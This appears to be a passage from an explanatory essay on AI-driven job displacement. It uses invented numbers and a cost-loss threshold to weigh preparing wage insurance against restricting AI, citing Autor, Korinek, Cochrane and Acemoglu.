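Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of lasting mass unemployment is 5% if AI resembles past technologies and 50% if it can also do the new jobs. A reader who is 90% sure that AI resembles the past should put the overall chance at 9.5%, and one who is only 50% sure should put it at 27.5%. Now suppose the chance that workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs recover slowly is 80% if AI resembles past technologies and 90% if it doesn't. The same two readers should put the overall chance at 81% and 85%. Whether AI is different therefore matters much more for forecasts of total employment than for forecasts about displaced workers, who have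 usually recovered slowly even when the technology was ordinary.

### When to prepare for something unlikely

A reader can think mass displacement unlikely and still want the government to prepare for it, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Autor holds both views. *Planning for the AI Jobs Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes his advice as "belt-and-suspenders" because he recommends developing AI that makes people's expertise more valuable and also having policies ready for those who lose their jobs.

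Let $C$ be the cost of preparing now and $L$ the extra loss if displacement comes and nothing is ready. Preparing pays if the chance of displacement, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

In an invented state, AI might suddenly displace 50,000 workers. A wage insurance program, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job, would cost $50 million and take two years to set up. Tawil cites research suggesting that such insurance raises the long-term earnings of workers displaced by trade, and it doesn't require officials to guess which skills will stay useful. If displacement comes before the state starts setting up the program, each worker loses $5,000 a year that it would have saved, after its running costs. The loss from delay is then 50,000 × $5,000 × 2, or $500 million, so the threshold probability of displacement is 50 ÷ 500, or 10%.

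Suppose the state's officials use the economists' 14% probability of rapid AI progress as a rough estimate of the chance of sudden displacement. The expected saving is 14% of $500 million, or $70 million, so they should prepare even though they think displacement probably won't happen. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier example, they should still prepare after a reassuring statement, which would lower their estimate to just under 13%, or an alarming one, which would raise it to about 25%.

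If better data gave the state a year's warning, the delay would shrink to one year and the loss to $250 million. The threshold would rise to 20%, and waiting would be the better choice at 14%. Korinek's claim in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" therefore depends partly on how long programs take to build compared with how early the data would show a problem. The threshold would also rise to 20% if the program worked only half as well as hoped. Retraining's weak record matters because a remedy that saves little is worth preparing only if displacement is likely.

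Acting too early can also do harm. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to "We Must Act Now" that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad, he wrote, that nobody had steered the steam engine. If early action causes harm $H$ when displacement doesn't come, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C+H}{L+H}$$

Suppose the state restricts the use of AI instead of setting up insurance. The restrictions cost the same and bring the same benefit if displacement comes, but they forfeit $300 million in productivity gains if it doesn't. The threshold is then 350 ÷ 800, or about 44%. At a 14% chance of displacement, Cochrane's objection rules out the restrictions but not the insurance. Acemoglu replies that AI companies are already steering the technology toward replacing people, so doing nothing also does harm. If he is right,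 $L$ is larger than in the example and the threshold for restrictions is lower, but $L$ would have to be about $2.2 billion, more than four times the assumed figure, to bring the threshold down to 14%.
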